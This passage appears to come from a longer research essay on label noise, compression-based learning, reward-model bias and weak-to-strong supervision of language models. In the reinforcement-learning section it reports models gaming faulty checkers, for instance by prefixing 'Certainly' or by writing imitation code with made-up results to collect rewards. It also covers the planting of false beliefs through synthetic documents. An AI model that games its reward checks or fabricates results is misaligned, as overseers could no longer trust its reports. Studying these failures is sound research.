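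The expression 2η(1 − η) also appears in an earlier result about a learner that never treats any label as noise. In *Shortest Program Interpolation Learning*, Manoj and Srebro (2023) study the rule of picking the shortest computer program that reproduces every label. When the label errors are purely random, the rule's error rate converges to exactly 2η(1 − η). With any other kind of noise, it stays at or below 1 − 2^(−H(η)), the same formula as the worst case for plain MDL.

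Such a learner does so well, even though a λ near zero can be disastrous, because of the language it uses. A general-purpose programming language can express random-looking corrections efficiently, so the shortest program that fits every label can keep the good rule and add the corrections to it. For example, the program could store each misfitting reply with its correction. It would then judge new replies as well as the good rule does, since few of them would match a stored one, but it would have to contain enough of each stored reply to identify it.

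Manoj and Srebro show that a shorter program exists, made up of the good rule and a hash function. The hash function is a fixed procedure that turns any reply into a random-looking 0 or 1, and an output of 1 reverses the rule's answer. A random function that outputs 1 with probability η makes exactly the right reversals on n training replies with probability of about 2^(−nH(η)). We can therefore expect to find one that works among about 2^(nH(η)) candidates, and specifying which one takes about nH(η) bits. But the function also reverses the rule's answer on a fraction η of new replies. The program then disagrees with a new label when either the supervisor erred or the function reversed the answer, but not both, which happens with probability 2η(1 − η).

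This shows what a learner gains by keeping its corrections separate from its rule, as a two-part code does. A learner that must put everything into one program makes extra mistakes because of its supervisors' past errors, even when those errors were purely random. The result is far from practice, though, because the program searches an astronomically large set of functions. *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length* (2023), another version of the same work, also notes that the proof doesn't extend to picking the smallest neural network that fits the labels.

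### A high λ amounts to distrust of the supervisor

A learner could also average over many rules instead of picking one. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, prove that a learner of this kind has the same worst-case error as the MDL learner at every fixed λ. They also work out what λ means for it. Using a λ other than 1 is equivalent to using plain Bayesian reasoning with a particular prior belief about the noise rate, one that gives a noise rate p the weight

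((1 − p)^λ + p^λ)^(−n/λ).

For λ above 1, this weight is largest at p = 0.5, and the peak gets sharper as n grows. The learner's prior therefore favors the hypothesis that its supervisors label at random, and it does so more strongly the more labels they provide.

In their formulas, the learner divides the value of each disagreement removed, log₂((1 − η)/η), by λ. If its rules disagree with 10 per cent of the labels, then at λ = 2 it acts as though the noise rate were 25 per cent. At λ = 100, it acts as though the rate were 49.5 per cent, and the value of each disagreement removed falls from 3.17 bits to 0.03.

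No fixed prior belief about the noise rate has the same effect. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under any prior that doesn't depend on the sample size n, the learner behaves as it would at λ = 1 as the data grows. To be sure of not overfitting, the learner has to discount the labels more heavily as it receives more of them. This is hard to justify as a belief about people, since hiring more reviewers doesn't make them less careful.

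### The cost to rare exceptions

The learner discounts accurate labels as much as mistaken ones. At a known noise rate of 0.1, it needs 40 labels to adopt a 100-bit exception with λ = 1. In a dataset of 10,000 labels with λ = √n = 100, it needs about 3,940, so the exception must cover 39 per cent of the data before the learner adopts it.

Even that is optimistic for Zhu and Srebro's own learner, which estimates the noise rate from the data. With λ = 100, the exception counts for 10,000 bits. Encoding the labels takes at most 10,000 bits without the exception and about 4,690 with it, so the exception can save at most about 5,310 bits. No evidence in a dataset of that size could make the learner adopt it.

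For a preference that appears in a fixed share of the labels, the question is how large the dataset has to be. Suppose the share is 0.1 per cent:

| Compression weight λ | Labels needed under the exception when n = 10,000 | Total labels before the learner adopts the exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 39,000 |
| log₂ n | 524 | 770,000 |
| √n | 3,940 | 1.6 billion |

Moving from λ = 1 to λ = √n squares the amount of data needed. The learner would need 1.6 billion labels, of which about 1.6 million would express the preference. Until it had that many, it would treat the labels expressing the preference as noise.

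The value of λ that minimises Zhu and Srebro's bound is √(n/(K + log n)), not √n, where K is the length of the best rule in bits. If that rule, including its exception, takes 108 bits, λ is about 9 for a dataset of 10,000, and the learner adopts the 0.1 per cent preference after about 12 million labels. But setting λ this way requires knowing K in advance. Letting λ grow only as fast as log₂ n also guarantees the best error rate in the end, and the learner adopts rare preferences after far fewer labels, but the bound on damage from fitting noise then shrinks only as fast as 1/log n.

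When λ grows with n, whether the model adopts an exception also depends on the total number of labels, not only on how many support the exception. Suppose a company has a million labels, 50,000 of which support the medicine exception. With λ = √n the threshold is about 39,400, so the model adopts the exception. The company then collects another three million labels, all about deliveries and refunds. The threshold doubles to about 79,000 and the model drops the exception, although nobody has provided evidence against it.

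None of this contradicts the guarantee about average error. A model that ignores a preference found in 0.1 per cent of cases disagrees with 10.08 per cent of new labels instead of 10 per cent, so it is almost as good as possible by the measure the theorems use. But on the affected questions it always gives the wrong answer, and agrees with the labels only where a reviewer made a mistake. With a million labels and λ = √n, about 900 of the reviewers' judgements could favour long replies about medicines and 100 oppose them, and the model would still reject those replies. Many such rare preferences could together make up a substantial share of the data, but the learner would need enough evidence for each one separately.

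Raising λ doesn't help the learner tell a preference from a systematic error either. A fixed λ multiplies every threshold by the same factor, so it changes when the learner adopts each rule but not the order. In the earlier example of a 40-bit preference and a 200-bit error that each affect 1 per cent of the labels, moving to λ = √n raises the number of labels needed to learn them from about 1,600 and 7,900 to 2.5 million and 62 million. The learner then spends much longer having learned only the preference, but this advantage exists only because the preference is shorter than the error.

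Ordinary training has no explicit λ, so a developer can't look up how strongly a network prefers simple rules. Marty and colleagues found a close correlation between predicted and actual switching points, but this doesn't reveal the strength of the preference, because multiplying every prediction by a constant λ would leave the correlation unchanged. A more direct test is to give a network labels known to be false and count how many it takes before the network starts to reproduce them.

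## Do language models filter out false answers in their training data?

Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, trained language models from scratch on mathematics problems with equal numbers of correct and false solutions, then measured which solutions the models favoured. The first version of the paper concluded that models favour correct solutions when the false ones are hard to compress, and that this preference grows with the number of bits needed to describe the errors. A later revision, retitled *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, withdrew the claim that the preference grows and reported a weaker preference overall, because the original measure had exaggerated the effect.

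The problems covered arithmetic, factorising, equations and differentiation. In the main corpus, each of 5,000 problems appeared with a correct solution and with a false one. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. When the errors were random, the false solution contained a one-off slip at some step and might end in 2x + 11. When the errors were coherent (systematic in the sense used above), the false solutions to every problem of the same type used the same wrong rule. If the rule was a(b + c) = ab + c, the false answer was 2x + 5. The main models had between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters, and further experiments used models with up to 3.08 billion.

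### Why comparing answers in pairs exaggerates the effect

The original measure was how often the model assigned a higher probability to the correct answer than to a false answer to the same problem. When the errors were random, the 86-million-parameter model did so in 87 per cent of pairs.

A problem has one correct answer but many possible false ones. Suppose half the answers in the training data are correct and the rest are split equally among five false answers. A model that has no preference and just reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50 per cent and each false answer 10 per cent, so the correct answer is more probable in every pairwise comparison with a false one.

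The revision therefore adds up all the false answers that the error generator could have produced for the problem. The aggregate share is

P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all possible false answers),

and a model that only reproduces frequencies scores 50 per cent. The two measures give very different results for random errors in the main corpus:

| Parameters | Pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher | Aggregate share of the correct answer |
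|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% |

The largest of these models favoured the correct answer by nine points over the baseline, and the smaller ones didn't favour it at all. In a second corpus, where each problem appeared only once with either a correct or a false solution, the effect appeared at 12 million parameters (57.6 per cent) and was about the same size at 86 million (59.4 per cent).

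A share below 50 per cent doesn't mean the small models favoured false answers. Krestnikov also trained models on a related set of problems with no false answers, where the share should be 100 per cent. The smallest model scored 64.1 per cent, because it hadn't learned the arithmetic well enough to rule out the wrong answers, while the largest scored 99.7 per cent.

With coherent errors, the correct answer's share in the main corpus was between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent, depending on model size. Most of the shortfall arose because the false answers were about half a character shorter on average, and shorter strings are easier to predict. On problems whose correct and false answers had the same length, the share was 46.7 to 49.3 per cent, so the models showed little preference between the truth and a consistent false rule.

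### What MDL predicts here

If half the answers in the data are wrong and nothing in the problem shows which half, an ideal MDL learner gives the correct answer a probability of exactly one half, because that minimises log loss. Krestnikov had expected compression to push the correct answer's share above 50 per cent when the errors were random. Random errors are still noise for an ideal learner, because it spreads the other half of the probability so thinly that no single false answer is nearly as likely as the correct one.

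When a model has to write down one answer, random errors cancel out in the output even if the model hasn't come to favour the truth. Krestnikov had the models generate solutions, always taking the most probable next character. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8 per cent of the problems, and models trained with coherent errors solved 35.5 per cent. The gap appeared at every size, including those at which the aggregate share showed no preference.

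The nine extra points at 86 million parameters need another explanation. The share compares the correct answer only with false answers that the error generator could have produced. If a model gave 50 per cent probability to the correct answer, 35 per cent to those false answers and 15 per cent to strings that never occur in the corpus, the share would be 59 per cent without any preference for the truth. The shares alone can't rule this out, because they don't show the total probability of the correct answer.

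### Longer error rules are not filtered more strongly

Two experiments tested whether models filter errors more strongly when the errors take more bits to describe. In the first, each false solution followed one of N wrong rules, chosen at random. With ten rules, recording the choice adds about 3.3 bits to every false solution. As N rose from 1 to 10, the percentage of pairs in which the smallest model ranked the correct answer higher rose from 46.6 to 88.3. The first version had presented this increase as evidence for the graded effect. But the aggregate share fell from 47.9 to 38.7 per cent over the same range. With more rules, the model divided its probability among more false answers.

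In the second experiment, which Krestnikov calls the description-length ladder, a fixed rule chose each problem's error from a stored table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. A longer table takes more bits to describe, so the correct answer should have gained with each step. The results at 86 million parameters were:

| Constants in the table | Share against the one false answer used | Share against all possible false answers |
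|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| 4 | 60.7% | 51.9% |
| 16 | 67.2% | 52.6% |
| 64 | 71.8% | 51.3% |

The first measure rises only because the models were worse at predicting which false answer a longer table would give. The share stayed roughly flat when measured against all the possible false answers. The prediction that models filter more complex systems of error more strongly therefore failed.

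It is less clear that the ladder counts against MDL itself. The exception condition sets a threshold for learning a rule, and once a learner is well past it, the rule's length in bits makes no difference. Each problem in the ladder had 18 possible answers, so learning the table saves up to about 4 bits on each false answer. If a constant takes 10 bits to store, even the 64-constant table saves more bits than it takes up after roughly 150 false answers. An ideal learner with thousands of examples would learn all four tables and end up at 50 per cent each time. Testing the threshold would require varying the number of false answers around the point where a table becomes worth learning, which the ladder didn't do.

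The single-constant table is an exception to the main result. It is as simple as a false rule can be, yet the correct answer stayed above 50 per cent at every model size, from 55.6 per cent in the largest model to about 63 in the smallest two. Krestnikov has no explanation for this and leaves open which properties of a false rule determine whether a model resists it.

### Predictable errors do better

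The aggregate share did depend on whether the model could predict the error. Krestnikov trained larger models on 500,000 texts and tested them on new problems. In most conditions the false answer came from a fixed table of ten errors, and only the rule for choosing among them varied. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the choice. Harder versions used the sum of the last digits of two or three numbers. Another version used the sum of all the numbers in the problem to choose from a larger set of errors, and no model learned to predict those errors.

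| How the false answer is chosen | Correct share, 474 million parameters | Correct share, 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By the sum of all the numbers | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| By three last digits | 48.8% | not run |
| By two last digits | 49.2% | not run |
| By one last digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| One false rule throughout | 49.9% | 49.3% |

Choosing by the sum of all the numbers is a short rule, but it gave the same results as random choice. This fits the argument of Finzi and colleagues that a rule helps a learner only if the learner can work it out. The errors were noise to these models, although someone who knew the rule could have predicted every one.

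The 43.4 per cent is harder to interpret, because the correct answer still received about 65 per cent when Krestnikov compared it only with the false answer that the rule selects. Together, the two figures imply that roughly 43 per cent of the probability went to the correct answer, 24 to the false answer that the rule selects, and 32 to false answers that the rule would never select for that problem. A model that had mastered the rule would have given those other answers no probability, so the correct answer's low share may mean only that the model was less sure of its arithmetic. The models trained on random and on predictable errors also saw different problems, and one set may have been harder to learn. The 11-point difference is well established, since it reappeared at every size from 418 million parameters up, but it doesn't show that the models came to favour the false system.

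### Frequency

As a coherent error becomes more common in the training data, a model quickly becomes more likely to rank it above the correct answer. The smallest model ranked the false solution higher in 53 per cent of pairs when correct and false solutions were equally frequent, in 72 per cent when 60 per cent of the solutions were false, and in 90 per cent when 80 per cent were. Comparing pairs is fair because each problem has only one false answer. A model that reproduced a 60:40 split exactly would rank the false answer higher in every pair, so the smallest model was following the majority imperfectly rather than exaggerating it.

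A language model can favour the correct answer even when random errors outnumber it in the training data. Krestnikov trained 86-million-parameter models on data with four different random errors for each correct solution. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the correct answer a probability of 20 per cent, but the trained models gave it 36.1 per cent, or 31.4 per cent on problems with answers of equal length. The problems had about eight possible false answers on average, which would leave each false answer with around 8 per cent, so the correct answer would usually still be the most probable.

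Part of the pattern carries over to ordinary text. When Krestnikov changed the names in Wikipedia paragraphs, always replacing a given name with the same substitute, models ranked the true paragraph higher in only 46 to 49 per cent of pairs. There is no meaningful comparison figure for random substitution, because it has too many possible results to add up.

These models learned to predict text from scratch and had no later training on human judgements. A commercial model, by contrast, can already expand brackets before it receives feedback from a mistaken reviewer. Krestnikov makes no claims about production models, and treats compression as an interpretation of the results, not as something the experiments measured. Other studies would need to test whether feedback training shows the same contrast.

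### Label errors in fine-tuning and reward models

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a pretrained model to sort messages, for example by which department should handle a customer's request. With clean labels, it sorted 86.9 per cent of new messages correctly. Replacing 20 per cent of the training labels with random wrong ones lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points when the same number of labels were replaced but each category always got the same wrong label, so that a mislabelled login question was always labelled as a password question.

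Each result comes from a single training run, and the fixed partners were the categories that the model already confused most, which may account for some of the difference. The mislabelled messages were chosen at random, so a rule could predict the wrong label but not which messages would have it. On average, four fifths of the labels in each category were still right, which probably limited the damage.

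The contrast is larger when a rule also determines which labels are wrong. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on human comparisons with direct preference optimisation, a method that needs no separate reward model. With unaltered labels, the trained model agreed with 63.3 per cent of test comparisons. Reversing 10 per cent of the labels at random lowered agreement to 62.3 per cent. Reversing the same share according to the answers' lengths, so that the labels favoured shorter answers, lowered it to 51.7 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. "Shorter is better" takes very few bits to state, and a pretrained model can already tell which of two answers is shorter, so under the exception condition a learner will pick up this kind of mistake early.

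Cho and colleagues also gave less weight to comparisons that looked fragile, meaning those on which the model's preference weakened most after a small harmful change to its parameters. With 20 per cent of the labels reversed at random, 30.1 per cent of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth of comparisons were reversed. The method found errors more often than chance would and improved the trained models, but about 70 per cent of the feedback it discounted most heavily was genuine.

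Random labelling errors also harm reward models, even if they leave the ranking of answers mostly intact. If one label in ten is reversed, a reward model using the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't fit the labels any better by scoring two answers more than ln 9 (about 2.2 points) apart, however clear the choice is. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped labels at random to measure how much this gap shrinks. In a small reward model, the average gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16 per cent of the labels were wrong. In a larger model, it halved at 33 per cent. The scores also depended more on length as the labels became noisier. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 at a swap rate of 50 per cent, where the labels carry no information.

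Reward models can learn a consistent bias from their training data even if nobody put it there deliberately. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined a widely used collection of comparisons. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the labels favoured that answer 54.4 per cent of the time. The researchers then wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in jargon, and found that reward models trained on the collection disagreed with the human majority on more than half of them. Across five such features, including vagueness and flattery, the models disagreed with the majority in 39.4 per cent of cases.

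A slight skew can have a large effect because a reward model has to rank answers. If a model learns that jargon wins 54 per cent of the time, it will score the answer with jargon higher when two answers are otherwise equal. Further training on pairs that penalised these features reduced the disagreement only to 32.5 per cent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that reward models will also absorb biases caused by raters' state while they work, if many raters share the same conditions, but doesn't measure this.

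*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports an apparently opposite result. Its reward model, which learned from graded ratings, performed worse when the researchers replaced half the labels with random ones but was hardly affected when they shifted the rating scale systematically. This is probably because shifting the scale mostly preserves the order of the answers. Systematic errors do harm when they change which answer is rated higher, but a reviewer who is consistently too generous still ranks good replies above bad ones.

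A model trained on another model's labels tends to repeat that model's mistakes. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) describes a model trained on a language model's labels to find names in text. The labelling model had also erred on about 80 per cent of the names that the trained model missed or marked only in part, and on 55 per cent of those it assigned to the wrong category. Some of this overlap must come from names that are hard for any model, so these percentages overstate how much the trained model inherited. The next section discusses whether a stronger model would have discarded these mistakes.

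Language models can also learn consistent falsehoods even when they have the means to reject them. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes fine-tuning language models on invented documents that all supported the same false fact. In some runs, every document opened with a warning that it was synthetic and false. The models could recognise this when asked, but the warnings made little or no difference to the implanted belief unless the falsehood was blatant, in which case they weakened it.

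### When the model can seek out the errors

In the studies so far, the number of labels affected by an error was fixed before training began. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the answers that the supervisor judges, so it can come to produce more answers that the supervisor misjudges.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on sums with decimals, using a program that marked each answer right or wrong. They deliberately added errors to the marking. Random errors mostly slowed the models down. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format also mostly slowed them down, because the models learned to use another format. Accepting wrong answers did more harm. When the program accepted any answer close enough to the right one, nearly every answer earned a reward by about training step 50, and the models stopped improving.

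In other runs, the program accepted any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly correct reasoning, and its accuracy levelled off too early. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation code with made-up results. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such errors, that accuracy in that run fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with correct marking.

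The error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of the outcome. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the program accepted by allowing only those on one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial error rate but made the final result worse, apparently because it pushed the model towards answers that were consistently too high or too low.

For random errors, Gupta and Joshi describe a simple theory. If the supervisor wrongly accepts a fraction ρ⁺ of bad answers and wrongly rejects a fraction ρ⁻ of good ones, the learning signal shrinks by the factor

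J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

When both rates equal η, J is 1 − 2η, the same factor as in the exception condition. The theory predicts that learning will slow but continue as long as J is positive. One model reached 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40 per cent of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. But another model collapsed at 30 per cent, where J is still positive, so tolerance of random errors also depends on the model.

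Occasional accurate feedback can help. When Egashira and colleagues marked answers correctly at one step in ten, the models that had stopped improving mostly recovered. To prevent the collapse, they had to mark correctly at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the habit that earned the undeserved reward and learned to combine it with correct answers.

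## Do strong models discard the mistakes of weaker supervisors?

In the experiments so far, language models mostly copied the errors they could predict. But researchers had planted many of those errors, and a supervisor's natural mistakes may be harder to predict for a model that knows more than the supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested this by having a small language model supervise a large one. The small model stood in for people who have to judge work they can't fully understand, such as a million lines of complicated code.

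They fine-tuned the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

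where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy with perfect supervision. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 70 and the ceiling is 80, the PGR is 0.5. A student that reproduced every judgement of its supervisor would have a PGR of 0.

The students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors, but could recover over 40 per cent when the two models were closer in size. Of the three tasks, students did worst on the one closest to learning human preferences. Its data were the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, and students usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap.

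Burns and colleagues suggest that the labels only have to elicit an ability the student already has from pretraining. In the exception condition, this would mean a small K.

### Letting the student disagree

To make the student rely less on its supervisor, Burns and colleagues added a confidence term to the training objective. It changes the target that the student trains towards on each example to

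(1 − α) × (supervisor's probability) + α × (student's own answer),

where the student's own answer is its current prediction rounded to 0 or 1. For the largest students, α rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training, so the supervisor's labels have the most influence at the start.

Suppose the supervisor gives a reply a 10 per cent chance of being acceptable, but the student's prediction rounds to 1. At α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.775. Even if the supervisor were certain that the reply was unacceptable, the target would be 0.75, so this label alone would no longer make the student agree with the supervisor.

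With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence term raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. It reduced the student's agreement with its supervisor mainly on examples the supervisor had got wrong. Smaller students did slightly worse with the term than without it.

The formula doesn't depend on who is right, though. If a reviewer correctly approves a long reply about medicines after the student has settled on rejecting it, the target is still at most 0.25. The method works on these datasets because GPT-4 is usually right when it disagrees with a much weaker model about a science question. We can't assume that when the question is what a particular customer wants.

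### Which mistakes students copy

Without the confidence term, students copied many of their supervisors' mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language datasets, stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that point required the correct answers. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly. The improvement therefore depends on the student having learned the task but not yet the mistakes, like the learner described earlier that has enough labels to adopt a short preference but too few to adopt a longer error.

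In a smaller experiment on science questions, Burns and colleagues controlled how predictable the mistakes were. They built supervisors that used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce their judgements exactly. The students did little better than these supervisors. When they instead flipped correct labels at random, matching the supervisors' accuracy, the students became far more accurate than their labels. When they added random errors to a predictable supervisor's labels, the students recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy. The students had therefore removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, which agrees with the experiments on errors in training text.

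In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, even though they were more capable of imitating them. This is probably because a small model's mistakes come from its limited ability, and a large model has no short description of them. People's mistakes may be easier to describe. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will say, because they train on human writing, whereas GPT-4 had not been trained to imitate small models beforehand. For such a future model, the exception "approve whatever a reviewer would approve" could have a very short description, so the model would learn it from a few labels.

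### How a stronger penalty corrects a supervisor

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) uses a simple model to show how a student can improve on its supervisor without any correct labels. The student and supervisor both use ridge regression, which predicts a label from a weighted sum of features and penalizes the weights in proportion to the sum of their squares. Like a higher compression weight, this penalty makes the learner follow its labels less closely, though it isn't measured in bits.

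Suppose the true weights have a total squared size of 1, and the supervisor learns without a penalty from twice as many labels as features, with label noise of variance 1. Moniri and Hassani's formula then gives the supervisor's weights a total squared error of 1, which is no better than setting every weight to zero. The student has no correct labels. It fits the supervisor's predictions on a very large number of new cases, with a penalty of 1, which makes each of its weights half the supervisor's. This reduces the squared error from noise from 1 to ¼, but it also halves the true part of the weights, which adds an error of ¼. The student's total error is therefore ½, compared with the supervisor's 1.

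The student can make this correction only if the supervisor's penalty was too small. The best penalty for the supervisor is the noise variance times the number of features divided by the number of labels, which is ½ here and would have given an error of 0.41. Moniri and Hassani prove that if the supervisor's penalty is at or above its best value, no ridge student can do better than the supervisor. If the supervisor's penalty is below that value, a student with more examples than features improves on the supervisor with any sufficiently small penalty. A student with fewer examples than features needs a penalty within a certain range, and in some cases no penalty works.

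A human reviewer who draws a firm rule from two customer complaints would be like a supervisor with too small a penalty. A cautious student would be right to discount that rule. But if a reviewer has overlooked a real pattern, making the student more cautious won't recover it.

Moniri and Hassani describe two other mechanisms. First, a student whose penalty falls mainly on irrelevant features can outperform even a supervisor with the best uniform penalty. Second, in their neural network setting, the student learns an easy, task-specific part of the problem from its supervisor while keeping a hard part that it learned in pretraining. For instance, reviewers might teach a model the company's preferred tone while the model keeps knowledge of pharmacology that the reviewers lack.

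A stronger general penalty has helped less than this theory suggests. Burns and colleagues tried increasing the penalty on the weights, randomly disabling parts of the network during training, and restricting how much fine-tuning could change the network. None of these helped significantly. Adding a term that favoured the student's existing answers did help, but that is a more specific preference than one for simple hypotheses.

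In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that the student's error can be lower than the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between them. Ordinary training minimises that disagreement, so the more closely the student fits the supervisor's labels, the less it can improve on them. Any method that improves on the supervisor therefore has to work against the training objective.

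### The student inherits only errors it can represent

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for which of a supervisor's errors reach the student. In their main case, the student can represent some directions of variation and not others, and training keeps the part of the labels that lies along the directions it can represent. Its squared error is then

(the part of the truth it can't represent)² + (the part of the supervisor's error it can represent)².

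Suppose a supervisor scores replies by weighting two independent features, length and whether the reply is about medicines. Its weights are wrong by 3 on length and by 4 on medicines, so its squared error is 3² + 4² = 25. The student can represent length but not medicines. It inherits the error of 3 and drops the error of 4, so its squared error is 9.

This assumes that the true weight on medicines is zero. If people really do want different replies about medicines, the same restriction removes a preference instead of a mistake:

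| The supervisor's weight on medicines is | True weights (length, medicines) | Supervisor's weights | Student's weights | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a mistake | 2, 0 | 5, 4 | 5, 0 | 25 | 9 |
| a genuine preference | 2, 4 | 5, 4 | 5, 0 | 9 | 25 |

The student receives the same labels and learns the same weights in both cases, but in the first it corrects its supervisor, and in the second it ignores a preference the supervisor reported accurately. If the true weight on medicines were 2, the supervisor and the student would each have a squared error of 13.

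Choosing the more accurate supervisor can therefore produce a less accurate student. In the first case, the supervisor has a squared error of 25 and its student has a squared error of 9. A second supervisor, whose weight is wrong by 4 on length and correct on medicines, has a squared error of only 16, but its student inherits all of it.

The formula holds only for squared error and for learners whose predictions depend linearly on their labels, so it does not cover ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network. A large pretrained model can represent most of the features that reviewers respond to, so it is more likely to weaken a preference than to delete it. The ridge student weakened preferences this way when it halved every true weight.

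### When supervisor and student make the same mistakes

A student can't correct a mistake that it would have made anyway. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested how much such overlap matters, using 12 pairs of models on 15 of the language tasks from the OpenAI study. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion. Before training the students, the researchers measured how similar each pair was with the formula

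(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions would agree on 82 per cent of them by chance. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, their similarity is 0.5. (The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer.)

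The more similar the supervisor and student were, the less the student gained from training, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation arose because students gained more when the supervisor started further ahead of them in accuracy. When Goel and colleagues controlled for that gap, the correlation weakened to −0.35, which is modest but unlikely to be chance. They didn't vary similarity independently of everything else, so the result doesn't establish that similarity causes smaller gains.

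On average, the students started at 75.1 per cent accuracy and reached 82.5 after training by weaker supervisors, which scored 79.2. Students trained on correct answers reached 86.3, so training by the weaker models closed about 46 per cent of the gap between the supervisors' accuracy and that of students trained on correct answers.

Goel and colleagues also looked at the test questions on which the supervisor disagreed with the student trained on correct answers. When the supervisor was wrong, the student trained on its labels gave the right answer 71.9 per cent of the time and repeated the supervisor's mistake the other 28 per cent. When the supervisor was right and the student trained on correct answers was wrong, the weakly supervised student was right only 42.2 per cent of the time, so it also failed to learn more than half of what only its supervisor could have taught it.

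Similarity between student and supervisor may become more of a problem as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes on two collections of multiple-choice questions. If developers use capable models to supervise each other, the student may share its supervisor's mistakes instead of correcting them.

Students can also fail when the mix of cases changes. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied tasks in which a misleading clue gives the right answer for most cases but not for a minority. Given enough labels, the student improved on its supervisor whenever the minority made up the same share of the supervisor's training data as of the data the supervisor labelled. The gain shrank as the two shares moved apart and could disappear. A supervisor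 trained on ordinary customer questions might therefore be a poor source of labels for a dataset with many more questions about medicines.

### The best possible improvement

In one idealised setting, the student's error is proportional to the square of the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 1 per cent of the variation in the correct answers, the student's is on the order of 0.01 per cent. Oliveira and Paquette (2026) derive this result in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* and prove that no choice of when to stop training gives a higher-order improvement.

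Their networks have two layers, and training changes only the second, while the first keeps its random starting weights. The supervisor has a limited number of neurons but is trained as well as possible, so all its errors come from its size. The student has infinitely many neurons. The correct answers follow a single spherical harmonic, a function on a sphere that is analogous to a pure tone in sound.

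Because the supervisor is too small, its errors spread over patterns more complex than the correct one. The student learns simple patterns first, so if training stops at the right moment, it has learned the correct pattern and barely begun to learn the errors. If training continues indefinitely, the student's error rises to match the supervisor's exactly. Oliveira and Paquette prove these results for formulas that approximate the networks' errors. They assume that the formulas apply to the networks themselves, and their simulations support this assumption.

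The right stopping time depends on how complex the correct pattern is and how large the supervisor's error is, and a developer without correct answers knows neither. Oliveira and Paquette also give examples in which simple and complex parts of the target need incompatible stopping times, so the improvement is smaller than quadratic. If an unusual preference is a complex part of what people want, a student that stops early enough to avoid learning its supervisor's errors may also fail to learn the preference.

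### Scores depend on an answer key

By 2026, AI agents had found much better methods for small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents try to raise the PGR on a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning earlier methods, and the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

One of the agents' methods reached a PGR of 0.78. It estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each example and combines the supervisor's label with the student's own prediction, which replaces the label where the supervisor appears unreliable. Another method, named after MDL, reached a PGR of 0.68. It trains the student first on the half of the examples that the supervisor labelled most confidently, on the theory that these contain the most compressible structure, then more cautiously on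 all of them.

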